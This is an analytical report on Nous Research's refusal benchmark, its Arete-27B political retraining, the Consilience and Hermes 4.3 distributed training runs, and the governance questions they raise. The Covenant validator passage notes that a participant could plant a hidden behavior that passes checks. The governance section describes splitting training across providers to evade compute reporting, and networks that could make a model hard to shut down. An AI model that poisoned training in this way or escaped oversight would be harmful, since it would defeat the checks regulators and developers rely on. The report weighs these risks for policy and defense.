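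The test measures how willing a model is to answer, not how neutral it is. A model could answer every political prompt with propaganda for one party and still score well. The test also does not check whether a model will refuse when its user wants it to, as a school might, although user control should include this. It provides little information about harm, because the judge looks for refusals, does not assess whether an answer would help a criminal, and counts a wrong answer the same as a useful one.

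Reversing the three categories is a value judgment by the developer. Few people would object to it, but it means that Nous, too, thinks a model should sometimes refuse regardless of the user's values. OpenAI and Anthropic accept the same principle and apply it to many more kinds of request. They and Nous therefore disagree about how many kinds of request a model should refuse, and "neutral" is a misleading name for Nous's shorter list.

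### A Qwen model with Western values

In November 2026, Nous openly chose a model's values. Its *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) presents a version of Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, that Nous had post-trained "to reinforce Western values." The original model refused or deflected some politically sensitive questions and answered others in the Communist Party's terms. China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025) points out that such biases are expected of Chinese models, since Chinese tests for AI models include questions that follow the Party's red lines.

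To measure the change, Nous wrote 803 prompts in seven categories: democracy, free speech, official ideology, the state's role in the economy, schooling, surveillance and privacy, and environmental questions. Each prompt came with two to four facts from a source article that a good answer should state. Another model, Grok 4.7, scored the answers without being told which model had written them. It also recorded whether an answer adopted the Chinese state's account as its own, and had to quote the phrase that did so. The share of such answers fell from 22% to 0.9%. The average score for facts rose from 2.32 to 2.98 out of 5.

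The first result is large, but the second is harder to interpret because the two measures overlap. An answer that gives the state's account in place of even one required fact scores zero for facts. If the 21% of answers that changed had all risen from 0 to 3, that alone would have raised the average by 0.63, nearly the whole gain. Arete may therefore have learned to stop giving the state's account without learning many new facts.

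The test also checks for bias in only one direction, so an answer that repeated Washington's talking points would count as free of propaganda. "Western values" is a broad label for what Nous measured, which is how the model talks about matters on which the Chinese state has an official position. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), which gave Chinese models standard questionnaires about morals and values, argues that American values already persist in them.

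The old leaning may not be gone, either. A month before Arete came out, Ozerov found that some retrained Qwen models leaned less toward Beijing but the original tendency could still "creep out." Chinese models also gave more pro-China answers in Chinese than in English, and Nous drew its prompts from English-language sources. Nous does not claim to have fixed every behavior that comes with the model's viewpoint.

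Arete fits badly with the principle that users choose the values, because in this case a company chose them. Quesnelle had said that the company should not decide them. Nous now writes that "labs and researchers" should keep creating models that match their own values, and it describes itself on its website as "Leading the American Open Source Movement."

Nous also gives a better defense. It argues that the leading labs share a similar worldview, so their models may all fail in the same way, and that open weights let others build different models. Users could then choose among many models, each with its own values. Nous published Arete's weights, training data and test, so anyone who dislikes the result can change it or build a rival. This is a reasonable case for variety, but it gives up the idea of a neutral model, and most people would still be choosing from whatever the labs decide to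 make.

Arete could still be consistent with the original principle if users can easily override its new defaults with prompts. Nous's 803-prompt test does not measure that. Ozerov found that telling a model in its system prompt that a company in the United States was using it generally reduced its pro-China lean, which suggests that retraining is not always necessary.

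## What the lab built after the investment, May 2025 to late 2026

According to Nous Research's release list, Psyche went live on May 14, 2025, less than three weeks after news of the Series A. Nous first used Psyche to pre-train a model called Consilience from scratch, aiming to end its reliance on other companies' weights.

### Consilience

Nous Research planned a 40-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a single high-end gaming graphics card, and wanted to train it on 20 trillion tokens. About 14 trillion would come from one collection of web pages and 4 trillion from a second, multilingual collection. Most of the rest was code, which Nous repeated five times. The lab wanted the model to represent "the entirety of the creative output of humanity" and chose not to favor text that raises test scores.

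The run covered only a small part of this plan. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a rival project, puts it at 1.2 trillion tokens, or 6% of the plan. The upper end of Epoch AI's range for the computation used in the largest training runs over the internet would mean about 2.5 trillion tokens, if that figure refers to Consilience. Psyche Foundation, the nonprofit that publishes the network's models, last uploaded Consilience files to Hugging Face on August 14, 2025. *Covenant-72B* still described the run as "ongoing" in March 2026, but Nous had turned to other work months earlier.

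Nous's posts about Consilience do not name the companies that supplied the computers. Lidin and colleagues describe the participants as whitelisted, which means each needed approval in advance.

Nous Research explained the change by saying that the run had shown that training over the internet works at this scale, and that the lab was now moving "from provability to performance." The run's slow pace may have been another reason. If 1.2 trillion tokens took three months, the full 20 trillion would have taken more than four years, or two on the higher estimate. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculates that at current rates of progress a training run should last no more than about four and a half months, because a developer who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will overtake a longer run.

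Lidin and colleagues ran the unfinished model through the same tests as several others:

| Model | Where it trained | Parameters | Tokens | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consilience | internet, approved participants | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 55.8 | 63.7 | 24.2 |
| INTELLECT-1 | internet, approved participants | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 71.8 | 70.3 | 32.7 |
| Covenant-72B | internet, open to anyone | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 80.9 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
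| Llama 2 7B | data center | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 73.8 | 76.2 | 41.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | data center | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 79.6 | 84.3 | 65.6 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so Consilience did no better than guessing. It also scored below Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 on all seven tests in the paper, although it had four times as many parameters and was trained on a little more text.

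That is a poor result, but it is weak evidence about Nous's training method. About a fifth of the planned text came from the multilingual collection, while the tests are in English. Developers also usually shrink each update as training goes on, which tends to improve the final model, and this run probably stopped too early to benefit. Consilience showed that ordinary internet links can support a run of this size, but it did not give Nous a base model worth building on.

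### Hermes 4 and Hermes 4.3

Nous released Hermes 4, its flagship model, in the month that Consilience stopped. The lab still relied on Meta's weights and a conventional data center to train it. According to the Hermes 4 technical report, post-training the largest version took 71,616 GPU-hours on a cluster of 192 GPUs, or about fifteen and a half days.

Hermes 4.3, which followed in late 2025, was the first Hermes model that Nous post-trained entirely on Psyche. It has 36 billion parameters and starts from Seed-OSS-36B, an open-weight model by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* compares two versions that the lab trained, one on a conventional cluster with AdamW and the other on 24 Psyche nodes in several data centers with DisTrO.

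The Psyche run processed 144,000 tokens a second. Each data exchange finished while the chips were still computing, so the slow connections did not slow training, and Nous reported about the same speed as in centralized training. The Psyche version also scored better than the centrally trained version on a set of standard tests. Nous published both models and their test results, so outsiders can check the comparison.

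This is the best evidence that Psyche could do useful work. It suggests that Nous lost nothing noticeable by using Psyche, but not that training across several sites makes a model better, since the two runs also used different optimizers and the gap could be chance. Nous also argued that Psyche can cut training costs dramatically, but gave no cost for either run.

The test used only 24 nodes, so it revealed little about the main weakness of Nous's method, which is that each machine must download more as others join. Post-training also needs far less computation than pre-training. ByteDance had already paid for the pre-training, so Nous now depended on ByteDance instead of Meta.

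### Psyche's status, and a rival that let anyone in

Nous had promised to move Psyche from approved participants to open access, but there is no sign that it did. In autumn 2025, someone building a computer around a new gaming card asked on Nous's forum about the odds of contributing meaningfully. The forum's last announcement about Psyche dates from October 2025.

The Psyche network now looks dormant. Nous Research has published no post about a Psyche run since Hermes 4.3, though it has not given up on training models and has written several posts about faster pre-training. On its careers page, the lab now introduces itself through Hermes Agent, says it "created" DisTrO, and lists no Psyche jobs. But it has not announced that the network is closed, and the code was still public when Hermes 4.3 came out.

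Nous had also not issued a token by July 2026, when The Block still described the token as "yet-to-launch". Any token rights that Paradigm got in 2025 were therefore for a token that still did not exist.

A company called Covenant AI did open its network, letting anyone join its Covenant-72B run without approval. Each participant was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, though, which ruled out hobbyists. The run used Bittensor, a blockchain whose participants earn rewards for computing work. This supports Malhotra's argument for Nous that payment over a blockchain can bring in computers. But at one stage participation fell below what the team needed, and the team had to extend the schedule.

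Covenant also had a working way to judge results from strangers, which Nous had described as an open problem. Lidin and colleagues explain that a program called a validator tests a sample of the updates that participants send in:

1. It measures how well the model predicts a small batch of text, applies one participant's update, and measures again. An update that improves the predictions earns a higher score.
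2. It compares the improvement on the text assigned to that participant with the improvement on other text. If the update helps more with the other text, the participant gets a negative score, because it has probably copied someone else's work.
3. The highest-scoring updates go into the model. The software first scales them so that one very large update cannot dominate the rest.

This avoids the rounding problem, since the validator checks only whether an update helps. It is a weaker defense against sabotage, because someone who planted a hidden behavior without harming the model's ordinary predictions could still get a good score.

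### What distributed training means for rules on computing power

Several laws decide which models to regulate by counting the arithmetic operations that went into training. The usual estimate is six operations per parameter per token: about two to make a prediction and four to work out the corrections. For the full Consilience plan, that gives:

6 × 40 billion × 20 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^24 operations

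The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 imposes transparency and incident-reporting duties above 10^26, as Rahman notes. The complete run would have used about half as many operations as the EU threshold, and training on the 1.2 trillion tokens that Lidin and colleagues report took about 3% as many.

Nous published a model whose training compute exceeded the EU threshold, but it did not need Psyche to do so. The largest Hermes 4 is based on Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train and which Nous could download. So far, open weights have done much more than distributed training to give small labs access to models of this size.

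Spreading a training run over many sites does not change the total compute it uses, so a developer who crosses a threshold this way has the same legal duties as any other. But enforcement becomes harder, because many proposals for overseeing AI rely on large data centers being easy to find by the space and electricity they use. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* of "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees a total large enough to report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting up bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks.

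Kryś and colleagues also worry that a model could become hard to shut down. Running a powerful downloaded model at scale still takes expensive hardware, usually in a data center, where a government can intervene. A network in which strangers' computers coordinate among themselves would have no central site where a government could do so. When they wrote in July 2025, no training network had reached that point. Psyche was some way from it, because participants needed approval and the lab chose what to train. Nous also showed every run on a public dashboard and recorded it on a public blockchain, so a regulator could have followed Consilience's training online.

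How soon this work matters depends on how large training runs over the internet can get. In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest such runs had used about 1,000 times less computation than leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. The computation they used had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with five-fold for leading models. If both trends held, training over the internet would catch up in five and a half years.

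Epoch AI doubts that they will hold, because the networks would have to find enough computers. It compares the networks with two earlier projects. Folding@home, which used volunteers' computers to simulate proteins, at its peak could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. The machines that run Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, which would buy a data center able to train a model with 3 × 10^27 operations. From these comparisons, Epoch AI estimates that the largest networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, and expects them to stay behind the leading companies for the rest of the decade.

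That range is wide because nobody knows whether model training would attract people the way medical research or Bitcoin did. Psyche's 24 nodes are far fewer than either attracted. Adding nodes also makes training less efficient. With DiLoCo, which reduces traffic by having nodes exchange updates less often, going from one node to eight wastes about a third of the computation. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 nodes would need six times as much computation as a single data center for the same result.

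These networks could cross the legal thresholds even while trailing the leading companies, because the thresholds are fixed and the leading models keep growing. A network the size of Folding@home would lag far behind the best models but could still exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Rahman concludes that a determined, well-funded developer could already evade rules based on the size of computing sites, though the cost makes little commercial sense today, and recommends combining chip registries with whistleblower programs.

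Epoch AI's forecast and Rahman's warning are compatible. A government that worries mainly about the most powerful models has several years to prepare, while one that wants to enforce a fixed threshold has less time. Growth has also been uneven. Covenant-72B, the largest published run of its kind in May 2026, used 4.8 × 10^23 operations by Rahman's figures, still within the range Epoch AI gave the previous December.

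Others also expect little effect in the near term, as the title of Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* suggests. Much of the current interest comes from large companies that cannot get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Each site would be enormous and belong to a known company, so distributing training this way would do little to hide it. Kryś and colleagues add that distributed training changes where the chips can be but not how many a developer needs, so they expect export controls on chips to remain useful.

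The most skeptical view of such oversight comes from Mueller, cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, who argues that computing power for AI is "just distributed computing" and that governing it is unrealistic because it would require control of all such infrastructure. That goes too far for now, since the strongest models still come from a few companies with very large data centers. It would be more accurate if networks like Psyche succeeded.

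### Hermes Agent and the $90 million round

Nous found a much larger audience with a product that does not need Psyche. According to its project list, Nous released Hermes Agent, open-source software that lets a language model carry out tasks on a computer, on February 25, 2026. The agent remembers a user's projects and writes reusable instructions for itself. People can give it work through apps such as Telegram, Slack and WhatsApp. They also choose which model it uses, and can pick one that Nous didn't make.

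The release came weeks after OpenClaw, a similar agent, went viral. By July, according to The Block, developers had given Hermes Agent about 214,000 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark. Nous also sold a hosted version for $20 to $200 a month, which gave the lab income that free model weights do not provide by themselves.

Hermes Agent fits part of Nous's case against centralized AI. Users can switch models, which makes them less exposed to one company's prices and rules, and they can keep the agent's memory on a private server. But someone who connects it to a closed model still gets the model developer's refusals and values, and the agent doesn't change who can afford to pre-train a model.

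In October 2026 Nous announced that it had raised $90 million. Dina, drawing on chief executive Dillon Rolnick's "A note on our fundraise", lists Nvidia, Microsoft's venture fund M12, Samsung, Robot Ventures, Union Square Ventures, Y Combinator and Menlo Ventures among the investors. The Wall Street Journal reported a $1.5 billion valuation, which Nous did not confirm. When The Block reported on the talks in July, Robot Ventures was leading the round and Nous was expected to raise at least $75 million.

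Dina does not mention Paradigm. The list of investors is incomplete, so Paradigm may have invested again without being named, but there is no public evidence that it did. The Block lists Paradigm only among the earlier backers. The new round brought Nous's total funding to about $160 million.

Rolnick called $90 million "modest in modern fundraising" and wrote that Nous had "always delivered more with less." As evidence, the lab said people had cloned the software (copied its code) more than 24 million times, and estimated that the agent accounts for about 2.5% of all the tokens that language models process worldwide. The number of clones is a poor guide to the number of users, because one person can copy the code many times and automated systems also copy it. Outsiders cannot check the 2.5% figure, which comes from Nous's internal estimates.

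Nous will spend the new money on Hermes for Businesses, a version that will let companies pick models by price and purpose, keep their use of AI private and own their internal knowledge. It will have well-funded competitors. Dina says that a startup called Instinct raised $1 billion for its own agent this year, and that Meta launched one in September. Nvidia, now an investor in Nous, has built a business platform on OpenClaw.
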